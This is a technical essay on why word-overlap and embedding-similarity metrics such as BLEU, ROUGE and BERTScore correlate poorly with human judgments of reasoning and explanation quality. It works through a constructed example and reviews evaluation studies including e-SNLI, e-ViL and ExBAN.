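# Why surface-overlap metrics fail to measure the quality of reasoning text

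## How overlap and similarity scores work, and what they are asked to measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out reasons along with their answers. This text may be an explanation that justifies an answer or a reasoning chain, a series of steps that leads to one. Researchers also call a reasoning chain a trace, a rationale or a chain of thought. A common way to score the quality of such text is to compare the model's text, called the candidate, with a reference, which is usually written by a person for the same question. Overlap metrics, of which BLEU and ROUGE are the best known, compute a score from the words or word sequences that the candidate and reference share. Embedding-similarity metrics such as BERTScore compute how close the two texts' vectors are, where a vector is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word or a whole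 text. Researchers built BLEU for machine translation, ROUGE for summaries, and BERTScore for translations and image captions. Much of the evidence suggests that these metrics do not measure anything useful in reasoning text.

Checking only the final answer, though simpler, would leave the reasoning ungraded, and a correct answer does not imply correct reasoning, as Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. Developers also need grades for the reasoning itself to train models and to guide a model's search for a solution.

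Human grading is slow and hard to repeat. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), the IBM researchers who invented BLEU, complained in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* that the committees rating translations change, that their criteria are vague, and that nobody knows whether a 4 on a five-point scale means the same as a 6 on a seven-point one. BLEU needs reference translations, but these cost money only once and anyone can reuse them. An evaluation then takes seconds, and no expert has to read the candidates. Speed still matters now that neural networks can do the grading. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU was up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

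Researchers still score explanations this way. In a competition in early 2026, models had to pick the better of two photographs and explain why. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 The 3rd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) Challenge*, scored part of the "reasoning quality" by averaging BLEU and ROUGE scores against explanations by professional imaging designers. They counted only the cases where the model had picked the right photograph, so that an elaborate defence of a wrong choice earned nothing. They added a language model as a second grader because word matching often misses the same meaning in different words.

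Overlap and similarity scores rest on an assumption that Papineni and colleagues stated for translation, that a machine's output is better the closer it is to a professional's. This is fairly safe in translation, since the source sentence fixes most of what a good translation can say. A reasoning problem fixes much less. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that most such problems have many solution paths, so a good solution may look nothing like the reference. A bad solution can also look very similar to the reference, because moving one or two words can be enough to break an argument.

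### Counting shared words: BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU works with n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it counts how many of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference, and divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate. This gives the precision pₙ. The count is clipped: a word that occurs twice in the candidate and once in the reference counts once, so a system gains nothing by repeating a safe phrase. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

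BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could get a perfect score by writing very little. When there are several references, BLEU uses the highest count of each n-gram in any one of them, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate.

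Papineni and colleagues added up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so BLEU began as a score for a body of translations. Scoring one text at a time, as people do with explanations, is a later adaptation. A single text may share no four-word run with its reference, which makes p₄, and therefore the whole product, zero. Many implementations therefore smooth the score by replacing a zero count with a small number.

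ROUGE has several variants. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, clipped in the same way. The original form divides this count by the length of the reference to give recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. Many users now report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). ROUGE-L replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

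A small example shows what these formulas do with an argument.

- Reference: "All dogs are mammals. Rex is a dog. So Rex is a mammal."
- Invalid candidate: "All dogs are mammals. Rex is a mammal. So Rex is a dog."
- Valid candidate: "Suppose Rex were no mammal. Every dog is one, hence Rex would be no dog. But he is."

The invalid candidate commits a textbook fallacy: Rex could be a cat, and both premises would still be true. The valid one is a proof by contradiction of what the reference concludes. These are the counts without regard to case and punctuation:

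| | Invalid candidate | Valid candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words (reference: 13) | 13 | 18 |
| Words shared with the reference | 13 | 6 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Longest common subsequence | 11 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| BLEU precisions, n = 1 to 4 | 13/13, 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 | 6/18, 0/17, 0/16, 0/15 |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0.85 | 0 |

The invalid text has the same words as the reference, but with "dog" and "mammal" swapped. Of its 12 word pairs, only "mammal so" is not in the reference. Two of the 11 three-word sequences and three of the 10 four-word sequences contain that pair, so they don't match either. The four precisions are therefore 13/13, 11/12, 9/11 and 7/10. Their product is 0.525, and its fourth root is 0.85. The texts are the same length, so BP is 1. The longest common subsequence omits only the two swapped words, so it contains 11 of the 13 words.

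The valid text and the reference share "Rex" twice, "is" twice, "mammal" once and "dog" once (the valid text has "dog" twice, but clipping counts only one). These 6 matches are out of 18 words in the valid text and 13 in the reference, so F1 is 12/31, or 0.39. A longest common subsequence is "Rex … dog … Rex … is", which has four words and gives an F1 of 8/31, or 0.26. The two texts share no pair of consecutive words, so BLEU is zero.

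Implementation details change these scores but not their order. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in MT Research*, count punctuation marks as separate tokens, the units that a metric compares. Counting punctuation this way raises the invalid text's score to 0.94. If smoothing replaces each zero count with 0.1, the valid text gets a BLEU score of 0.02. The average of BLEU and ROUGE-L, as in the photograph competition, would then be 0.85 for the invalid text and 0.14 for the valid one.

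Adding the proof by contradiction to the reference set would raise the valid candidate to a perfect BLEU score. The fallacy would still score 0.85, because a new reference doesn't remove existing matches. The Rex example is constructed, so it shows that overlap can rank a fallacy above a proof, but only experiments on real model output can show how often that happens.

### Comparing vectors: BERTScore and sentence cosine

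Overlap metrics also give no credit for paraphrase, which is an older and better-known defect. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, show that for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". They also observe that BLEU hardly penalizes swapping cause and effect ("A because B" for "B because A") when A and B are long phrases. The Rex fallacy is similar to that swap.

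BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A neural network, BERT or one of its successors, reads each text and gives every token a vector that depends on the tokens around it, so "dog" in one sentence and "dog" in another get somewhat different vectors. The similarity of two vectors u and v is their cosine, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

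Each token in the reference then takes as its partner the most similar token in the candidate, and the average of these best similarities is the recall. The same procedure from the candidate's side gives the precision:

R = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where x₁ to xₖ are the vectors of the reference's k tokens and y₁ to yₘ those of the candidate's m tokens. F1 combines the two as before. Computer scientists call this matching greedy, because every token takes its best partner even if another token has already taken the same one.

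Zhang and colleagues describe two options. The first weights tokens by inverse document frequency, the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain the token, so that rare words count for more. The second rescales the score, because raw values fall in a narrow band and a number that looks high may be ordinary. They paired a million random sentences with unrelated ones, took the average score b of these pairs, and replaced R with (R − b)/(1 − b). This makes the score easier to read without changing any ranking.

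Sentence cosine is a cruder score that compares one vector for the whole candidate with one vector for the whole reference. A network such as Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT tuned to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, produces both vectors, and the score is the cosine between them. The same calculation works without a reference. For example, *ROSCOE*, a set of scores for reasoning chains, includes the cosine between the vectors of the whole chain and the problem's context, according to *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025).

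The score the Rex fallacy receives from such metrics depends on how much word order affects the vectors. Older word vectors stay the same in every sentence, so each word of the fallacy would have an exact match in the reference, and greedy matching would return 1.00. The cosine between the averages of the word vectors would also be 1.00. Only the network's adjustment of each vector to its context can make the fallacy score differently from a perfect copy. Zhang and colleagues argue that these adjustments capture order and long-range dependencies well. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, are less confident and warn that sentences with opposite meanings can be scored as similar.

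### Different things that "quality" can mean

A reader also can't tell from a score of 0.85 which property of the text it measures. "Quality" can refer to at least six properties of a reasoning text, and a text can have some of them and lack others.

A reasoning text is factual if each statement in it is true, or at least agrees with the problem. If Rex is in fact a dog, every sentence of the invalid candidate is true, so the candidate is factual. It is still invalid, because validity requires each step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier, who call agreement with the problem "groundedness", illustrate the difference with the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". The step is ungrounded if the problem says he died in 1955, and invalid if earlier steps say he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

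Lee and Hockenmaier treat coherence as a third property, though many researchers count it as part of validity. A step is coherent if the text has already supplied what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if the text hasn't explained where the 42 came from, even if a reader could derive it. Judgments of coherence vary because readers differ in what they need to see written out. Annotators of one dataset marked the step "A part of something is present in that something" necessary, while annotators of another marked it unnecessary.

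Utility is how much the text helps a person or a model reach an answer. Lee and Hockenmaier mention measuring the utility of a single step by checking whether it belongs to a known correct solution, or by estimating the probability of reaching the correct answer from that point on. Invalid reasoning leads to correct answers more often than one might expect. In ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems, the rate of invalid solutions with correct answers reached 51.8% on an olympiad-level problem set.

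Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the text. It matters for any study that uses human ratings as its standard, because a hurried rater may reward a smoothly written fallacy and mark down a correct but clumsy proof. Where possible, Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, over judgments of plausibility.

The last property, faithfulness, is whether the text reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing it by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. A text can pass this test and still be wrong if the model relied on bad reasoning. Comparison with a reference cannot measure faithfulness, even in principle, because two models could write the same explanation word for word when one relied on it and the other reached its answer by a shortcut.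 Any score computed only from the candidate and the reference would be the same for both. The other five properties could correlate with overlap, and experiments can test whether they do.

Papers define "faithfulness" differently, so a report that a metric "correlates with faithfulness" could mean any of several things. Lee and Hockenmaier report that the most common definition is logical consistency with the problem and the earlier steps. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) defines it as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. In *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026), a language model grades faithfulness from 1 to 5 according to whether the text makes accurate claims about an image. The *ROSCOE* faithfulness score is an average of embedding similarities between the steps and the problem.

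### How researchers test a metric

Papineni (2002) proposed treating automatic metrics "as predictors of human judgment" and grading them by their correlation with it. This is still the standard procedure. People judge a set of texts, the metric scores the same texts, and a coefficient between −1 and 1 measures how well the two sets of judgments agree.

Three coefficients are in common use, and *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) sets out how they differ. Pearson's measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the two scores rise together, in a straight line or not. Kendall's tau compares pairs. If two scores put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, with no ties, then

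τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The photograph competition gives an example, with a language model as the grader instead of a human. Qin and colleagues list ten teams with both an overlap score and a grade from the model. The two scores agree on the order of 27 of the 45 possible pairs of teams and disagree on 18, so tau is 9/45, or 0.20. Spearman's coefficient is 0.28. The team from Nankai University got the best grade from the model but came ninth on overlap. The two scores clearly do not measure the same thing, but this comparison is weak evidence about which one is right. The overlap scores come from the validation images and cover only correct choices, while the grades come from the test images and cover all choices, and the grader is not a human expert.

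Four of those ten teams have overlap scores between 0.170 and 0.178, so a little noise would change their order. Kendall's tau gives a near-tie the same weight as a wide gap, a weakness *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) examines in detail. Spearman's coefficient has a similar problem. This is partly why WMT, the main machine translation conference, switched to Pearson's coefficient in 2014 for ranking systems in its yearly comparison of metrics.

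Pairwise agreement is easier to interpret. Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from a public chat site, each with two answers and a user's vote, and checked how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer the user preferred. With five references, all written by strong language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. Random choice would agree 50% of the time, but a more informative comparison is always choosing the longer answer, which agreed 65.1% of the time. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning prompts, which they thought was probably because equivalent expressions can be written so differently.

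When there are no human votes, researchers can pair a correct text with an incorrect one and count how often the correct text scores higher. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses this measure, called contrastive accuracy, for translations. On the Rex pair, BLEU-4, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L each have a contrastive accuracy of zero out of one, because none of them scores the correct text higher.

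Each of these measures can apply at two levels. Item-level agreement is about whether the metric gives the better explanation the higher score when individual texts are compared. System-level agreement is about whole models, after averaging over many texts. Agreement can be high at system level but poor at item level, because errors on single texts can cancel out in the average. Oliva and colleagues compiled how each metric's inventors first tested it, and for both BLEU and ROUGE the original evidence was at system level only.

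Papineni and colleagues reported that BLEU's scores for translations from Chinese had correlations of 0.99 with monolingual judges and 0.96 with bilingual ones. But they compared only three machine systems and two human translators, and including the humans probably made the ranking easier. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore at both the system and segment levels, using 149 systems from the 2018 WMT data. For German to English, its F1 version reached a system-level correlation of 0.999, against 0.971 for BLEU. For Turkish to English, which had only five systems, the F1 version fell to 0.499 and the recall version to 0.054, while BLEU had 0.657. With so few systems, one badly scored system can determine the correlation.

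*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) distinguishes three ways to group scores before correlating them to measure item-level agreement. Grouping by item compares several candidates for one problem and then averages over problems. Without grouping, all texts go into one pool. Grouping by system compares the texts of one model with each other. The choice matters for reasoning text. A metric could do well in the pool merely because easy problems get both short, reference-like solutions and high human ratings, and still fail to pick the best of five solutions to the same problem. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compares twelve measures, which combine four groupings with three coefficients, so a claim that a metric "correlates with human judgment" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

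Methods for comparing systems have also become more refined. Plain pairwise accuracy measures how often the metric and human judges rank two systems in the same order. Soft pairwise accuracy, which *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes, also accounts for how statistically certain each ranking is, so a disagreement over two nearly equal systems lowers the score only slightly. WMT used it as an official measure in 2024 and 2025.

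For comparison with the overlap metrics, *Filtered Reasoning Score* tests a language-model judge on individual reasoning chains. Ten annotators labelled 500 samples without seeing the judge's scores, and their labels had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with those scores.

### BLEU as a surrogate endpoint

Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) compares BLEU to the surrogate endpoints used in drug trials. Trials often measure a surrogate, such as the amount of virus in an AIDS patient's blood, because it is quicker to measure than what patients care about, which is a longer or better life. A surrogate is worth trusting only where earlier studies have shown that it predicts the real outcome. Reiter argues that counting shared words is likewise of no interest in itself, so a BLEU score is informative only where validation studies have shown that it correlates with something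 that matters, such as human judgments of quality.

Reiter then collected those studies through a systematic search in 2017, which found 284 correlations in 34 papers. Reiter used thresholds from the German institute that assesses medical treatments, which class a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as too weak for a surrogate measure. BLEU's correlations mostly reached 0.70 only when it was used to compare whole machine translation systems. They were poor for individual translations, and poor for systems that generate text from data, whether BLEU scored whole systems or single texts. Reiter concluded that BLEU can help developers of translation systems weed out bad ideas quickly, but that the evidence does not support using it outside translation, for single texts, or as the main proof that a new method works.

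Two further findings weaken even the favourable part. First, BLEU's correlation with human rankings is unstable. Ten WMT papers reported it for the same language pair in the same domain, news. From German to English it ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013, and from English to German from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013. A surrogate is useful because it can replace human measurement in new cases, and a correlation that varies this much from year to year gives little assurance about the next case. Second, almost all of the studies used ratings or rankings by people in artificial settings. Only one correlated BLEU scores for whole systems with how well people performed a task, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

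Reiter's survey covers only BLEU, and the papers it reviews predate model-written reasoning chains, so it doesn't show how well any metric works on them. Its argument still applies, though, and puts the burden of proof on whoever reports the score. Anyone who grades explanations with ROUGE-L first has to say which outcome the score stands in for, such as validity or usefulness to a student. They then need a study in which ROUGE-L predicted that outcome on the same kind of text and at the level at which the score will be used. A high correlation in translation is not enough, because BLEU's own correlation varied from year to year even within translation.

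## Explanations compared with human ratings: e-SNLI and e-ViL

The validation Reiter asks for requires people to judge the same explanations a metric scores. Researchers ran several such studies between 2018 and 2022, mostly on explanations of one or two sentences. They found that BLEU sometimes ranks whole models sensibly, but overlap and embedding-similarity metrics distinguish poorly between good and bad individual explanations.

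### e-SNLI: equal scores for people and for a mostly wrong model

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected explanations for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis that an adult is walking away empty-handed. A crowdworker explained this label by noting that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

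The explanations cover an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers highlighted the words they thought determined the label and then wrote an explanation based on them. They wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

Because each example had three human explanations, Camburu and colleagues could also score people with BLEU. They used the first two explanations as references and the third as the candidate, which scored 22.51. (Papers on explanations usually multiply BLEU by 100, so this would be 0.2251 on the scale of the Rex example.) Their first model scored 22.40 against the same two references, so by BLEU its explanations were about as good as a person's.

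They then graded the first 100 test items by hand. An explanation that gave k of the n arguments it needed scored k/n. The model had predicted the right label for 80 of the 100, and only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. They had graded 1,000 randomly sampled crowdworker explanations the same way and found an error rate of 9.62%.

Two other models generated the explanation first, and a separate network then predicted the label from the explanation alone. One of the two models had attention, which lets a network give more weight to particular words of its input as it generates text.

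| Writer | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 22.51 | about 90% |
| Model that predicts the label, then explains | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Model that explains first, no attention | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Model that explains first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |

BLEU ordered the three models correctly, but this is weak evidence in its favour, since a random ranking would be right one time in six. The order would stay the same if the items the first model labelled wrongly were included and their explanations all scored zero, which would lower that model's figure from 34.68% to about 28%. But the sample is only 100 items, so each gap of about 15 points between neighbouring models is, by a rough calculation, only about two standard errors.

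The best model also scored five BLEU points higher than the crowdworkers, even though about a third of its explanations were wrong, so a developer who saw only the BLEU scores might think the problem was solved. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was not reliable for their task and relied on human grading from then on.

Overlap metrics fail partly because a wrong explanation can differ from a right one by a single word. Given a premise about three firefighters coming out of a subway station, one model wrote that firemen "are putting out of a subway station", and that this doesn't imply they are putting out a fire. Replacing the first "putting" with "coming" would have made the explanation correct. The explanation got a zero, but its BLEU score against the corrected version would be about 87.

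### The many-wordings problem

The crowdworkers' explanations also had a low BLEU score, 22.51, although about nine in ten were correct. The score mostly reflects how differently people word correct explanations.

Valid explanations often differ in more than wording. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, give an example from e-SNLI. In the premise, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by. In the hypothesis, he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. One model's explanation of the contradiction was that the man can't do both acts at the same time. Another's was "Happy people are not angry people." Each identifies a real conflict, and Camburu and colleagues accepted an explanation of a contradiction if it named at least one. But the two explanations share no words, so if one were the only reference,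 the other would have a BLEU score of zero.

Embedding-similarity metrics can give credit for a paraphrase of the reference explanation, but a competent writer may give a different reason, which is not a paraphrase. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that human peer reviews of scientific papers had BERTScores of only about 12 to 18 with each other, on a scale from −100 to 100, and takes this as a sign that reviewers respond to a paper in quite different ways. Adding references helps only if they cover the reasons a competent writer might give.

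A model can score higher than people because it learns the habits of a whole group of writers. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google language model, on e-SNLI. It got a BLEU score of 33.7, compared with 22.5 for people. They also had five crowdworkers judge each of 100 model explanations, and counted an explanation as correct if most of the five accepted it. 90% of the model's explanations counted as correct, compared with 78% of the human references.

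People preferred the model, and it also scored higher on BLEU. Narang and colleagues still doubted that the higher score meant better explanations, and thought the model had probably learned spurious features of the references. This is plausible, since a model trained on half a million explanations can learn the most typical phrasing, while each worker has a personal style. Camburu and colleagues had replaced the most formulaic explanations, but a typical style remains. The size of the lead is also uncertain, because the two BLEU scores come from different implementations. Schuff and colleagues rescored the model's explanations with their own setup and got 29.01.

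Narang and colleagues ran into a worse problem on CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense questions. Explanations they wrote themselves had a BLEU score of 0.51 out of 100, while their model's scored 5.17. Many of the dataset's reference explanations were nonsense, such as one that explains the answer "cooties" with the words "american horror comedy film directed". Raters accepted only 16% of the references, so similarity to them was a poor sign of quality.

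### e-ViL: 3,566 rated explanations

The e-SNLI figures compare averages. Testing whether a metric can judge single explanations requires human ratings of many more of them. In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) collected such ratings for explanations of answers about images, and described their study as the largest of its kind at the time.

e-ViL used three datasets. VQA-X has questions about photographs. e-SNLI-VE is e-SNLI with a photograph in place of the premise. VCR has questions about film stills, and answering them takes a lot of common sense, such as guessing what a person in the scene would do next.

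Four models each explained 300 correct answers per dataset, for a total of 3,600 explanations. Three crowdworkers saw each explanation after answering the question themselves. Kayser and colleagues discarded the ratings of anyone who answered wrongly, which left 3,566 explanations with at least one rating. The workers said whether the explanation justified the answer, and their replies counted as 1 for "yes", 2/3 for "weak yes", 1/3 for "weak no" and 0 for "no". Each worker also rated the human reference explanation for the same item, without knowing which explanation was the human one.

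Kayser and colleagues then computed Spearman correlations between each explanation's average rating and its score on each metric. The metrics included METEOR, an overlap metric that can also match synonyms, and BLEURT, a version of BERT trained to predict human ratings of a candidate from the candidate and the reference.

| Metric | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.032 | 0.222 |
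| BLEU-4 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.216 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 | 0.238 |
| METEOR | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.288 |
| BLEURT | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 | 0.248 |
| BERTScore | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 | 0.293 |

BERTScore had the highest overall correlation with the human ratings, but at 0.293, its ranking accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the human ranking. On VCR, BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings.

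The overall correlations probably overstate slightly how well the metrics match human ratings. For BLEU-4, the correlation is 0.216 for all explanations together, but the average for the three datasets is only 0.183. VQA-X explanations got higher human ratings and much higher BLEU scores than VCR explanations, so part of the overall correlation comes from the difference between an easy dataset and a hard one.

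Kayser and colleagues suggest that the correlations differ between datasets because some datasets allow more ways to explain the same thing. They show how correct explanations can vary with the question of whether a girl is happy. One explanation could point to her big smile, and another to the goal that her team has just scored. Explanations in VCR are more complex or more speculative, so they can vary more. In VQA-X there is often one obvious explanation, such as that a woman is surfing because she is riding a wave on a surfboard.

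I would expect this to be part of the story, but the study did not test it directly.

 Noisier ratings on VCR would produce the same pattern, because noise lowers every metric's correlation, and no explanation had more than three raters.

The metrics were not reliable at system level either. These are the results for VQA-X, with the human ratings as percentages:

| Model | Human rating | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
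|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 71.5 | 23.2 | 87.0 |
| RVT | 67.1 | 17.4 | 85.7 |
| PJ-X | 65.4 | 22.7 | 84.6 |
| FME | 63.2 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

BLEU-4 ranks e-UG first, as the raters do, but ranks the other three models in exactly the reverse order. The two rankings agree on three of the six pairs of models, so Kendall's tau is zero. BERTScore gets only one pair wrong, for a tau of 0.67. The raters' scores for the lower three models are fairly close, so putting those models in the wrong order is not a serious error.

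The results on e-SNLI-VE are stronger evidence against BLEU-4. Raters gave e-UG 68.9 and RVT 59.4, but both had a BLEU-4 score of 9.6. Kayser and colleagues also trained a model that wrote explanations from only the hypothesis and the answer, without seeing the image. Its BLEU-4 score was 9.5, higher than those of PJ-X (7.3) and FME (8.2), which did see the image. Nobody rated this model's explanations, so they may have been better than one would expect. Still, raters said that e-UG's explanations misdescribed the image less often than the other models' (15.9% of the time across the three datasets, against 20.4% to 25.0%), and BLEU-4 on e-SNLI-VE hardly reflects this advantage.

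Rating one model on one dataset cost between $108 and $117. That is cheap for a final comparison but expensive for choosing among dozens of training settings. Kayser and colleagues chose their settings using a combination of BERTScore and overlap metrics.

### ExBAN: word overlap against embeddings

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, found a clearer advantage for metrics based on neural networks. They asked 85 people to explain three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some events make others more or less likely. In one, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people rated the collected explanations, called ExBAN, from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. Explanations with top ratings for both were used as the references.

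For informativeness, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.39 for BLEURT, 0.37 for BERTScore, 0.31 for BLEU-1, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.13 for BLEU-4. The order was similar for clarity, with 0.34 for BLEURT and 0.10 for BLEU-4.

Two explanations of the same network, about the price of a crop, show how word-overlap metrics can score a worse explanation higher. The first says that the harvest and any subsidies dictate the cost, which determines whether anyone buys the product. It was rated 7 for both informativeness and clarity. The second ends in "cost then buys??" and was rated 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. BLEU-1 was 0.18 for the good explanation and 0.28 for the bad one. BERTScore was 0.20 for both. BLEURT scored the good one higher, by 0.51 to 0.30. So did BLEU-2 and ROUGE-2, which count word pairs, but only by 0.09 to 0.

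People wrote all the explanations in the study, so it provides little evidence about the mistakes that models make. Clinciu and colleagues removed explanations on which the raters were split, which left 142 and probably made it easier for the metrics to match the ratings. With so few explanations, the gap between BLEURT and BLEU-1 could easily be due to chance, though the gap between BLEURT and BLEU-4 is less likely to be. The ratings for informativeness and clarity had a correlation of 0.82, so the raters may not have separated an explanation's content from how well it was written.

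The metrics also rank differently in the two studies. METEOR nearly matched BERTScore in e-ViL, but in ExBAN it had the lowest correlation with informativeness, 0.09. BLEURT came first in ExBAN but behind METEOR in e-ViL. Embeddings seem to help somewhat, but one couldn't predict from these results which metric would work for a new kind of explanation.

### BLEURT as a substitute for a user study

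The ExBAN result led Schuff and colleagues to ask whether BLEURT could replace a user study. They had seven models explain 100 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, half of which required a lot of outside knowledge, and included the human reference explanations as an eighth condition. Crowdworkers rated whether the label was correct and whether the explanation was correct, was grammatical, and included the common sense it needed. Each condition received 500 ratings for each of these four qualities.

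The models' BLEU scores ranged from 18.84 to 29.01 and their BLEURT scores from −0.822 to −0.511. Yet readers' ratings of the models at the two ends of these ranges did not differ significantly on any of the four qualities. The BLEU gap was 10.17 points, while researchers often publish a gain of one or two points as progress.

In two pairs of models, raters called one model's explanations correct significantly more often than the other's, and that model also had the higher BLEU and BLEURT scores. But the score gaps in these pairs were smaller than the largest gaps between models, so the size of a gap was a poor guide to whether people would notice a difference.

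A lack of significant differences also doesn't prove the explanations were equally good. Schuff and colleagues discarded the 31% of responses that took less than five minutes, which suggests many workers were rushing, and careless ratings hide real differences. But the human references are still a problem for the metrics, because a reference scores a perfect 100 against itself, yet the raters put the references in the lower half on all four qualities. Schuff and colleagues suggest that e-SNLI may no longer separate strong models.

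### Grammar is easier to track than sufficiency

The metrics may measure how well a text reads, if they measure anything. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, built a system that rewrites a language model's explanations to make them shorter and more to the point. Three crowdworkers rated explanations from 1 to 3 on several qualities. Li and colleagues then compared the ratings with BLEU and BERTScore on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. Both metrics were consistent with the ratings for grammar, but often not with those for conciseness or sufficiency, which is whether the explanation says why the answer is right. Raters liked many explanations that had low BLEU scores, and BERTScore had the same problem to a lesser degree.

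The averages show what this can do to a comparison of systems:

| System on ECQA | Grammar | Sufficiency | Conciseness | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original explanations | 2.88 | 2.02 | 1.73 | 3.15 | 84.38 |
| Rewritten explanations | 2.97 | 2.17 | 2.59 | 2.78 | 85.02 |
| BottleSum, which extracts phrases | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.75 | 3.78 | 84.75 |
| Small model trained on ECQA | 2.94 | 2.40 | 1.84 | 11.22 | 87.67 |

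On ECQA, rewriting the explanations improved all three ratings and raised BERTScore, but BLEU-4 fell. On e-SNLI both metrics rose with the ratings, so BLEU does not always fall when explanations improve in this way. Explanations from the model trained on ECQA's own explanations scored four times as high on BLEU-4 as the rewritten ones. They were somewhat more sufficient but much less concise, which can't account for such a large gap. The model probably scored higher because it had learned the style of the references.

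BLEU may track grammar among individual explanations in this study, but it is not a dependable measure even of grammar. Raters found BottleSum's text by far the least grammatical, yet its BLEU-4 score was higher than that of the original explanations.

### Studies of current models

All of these models are now old, and current models probably make subtler errors than writing that a fireman is "putting out of" a station. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the e-ViL comparison on current models with human ratings of thousands of explanations.

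The closest study, *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), tested the legal reasoning of 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on German law cases. A solution has to name the relevant rule, define its elements, apply each of them to the facts and draw a conclusion. Three people graded each of 45 solutions, 15 of them written by models, without knowing who or what had written it. On those 15, BERTScore correlated with the human grades at 0.59, which is higher than anything in the e-ViL table. But with so few solutions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85.

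A language model that graded the solutions by a rubric reached 0.76 over the human-graded set. It also read the reference solution, so it had all the information that BERTScore had but used it differently. Human graders often disagree with each other too. Nagl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams, and the highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

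Like older studies, *CUS-QA* (2025), which tests open-ended question answering, reports that BLEU and ROUGE-L are more reliable for ranking whole systems than for scoring single answers. Their correlations with human judgments of correctness were above 0.85 at system level, where BERTScore did worse than both. The high system-level correlations may not carry over to explanations, which can be worded in more ways than short factual answers. In *BALSAM* (2025), a set of tests for Arabic language models, the correlations of BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore with human judgments varied widely between categories and were low on average.

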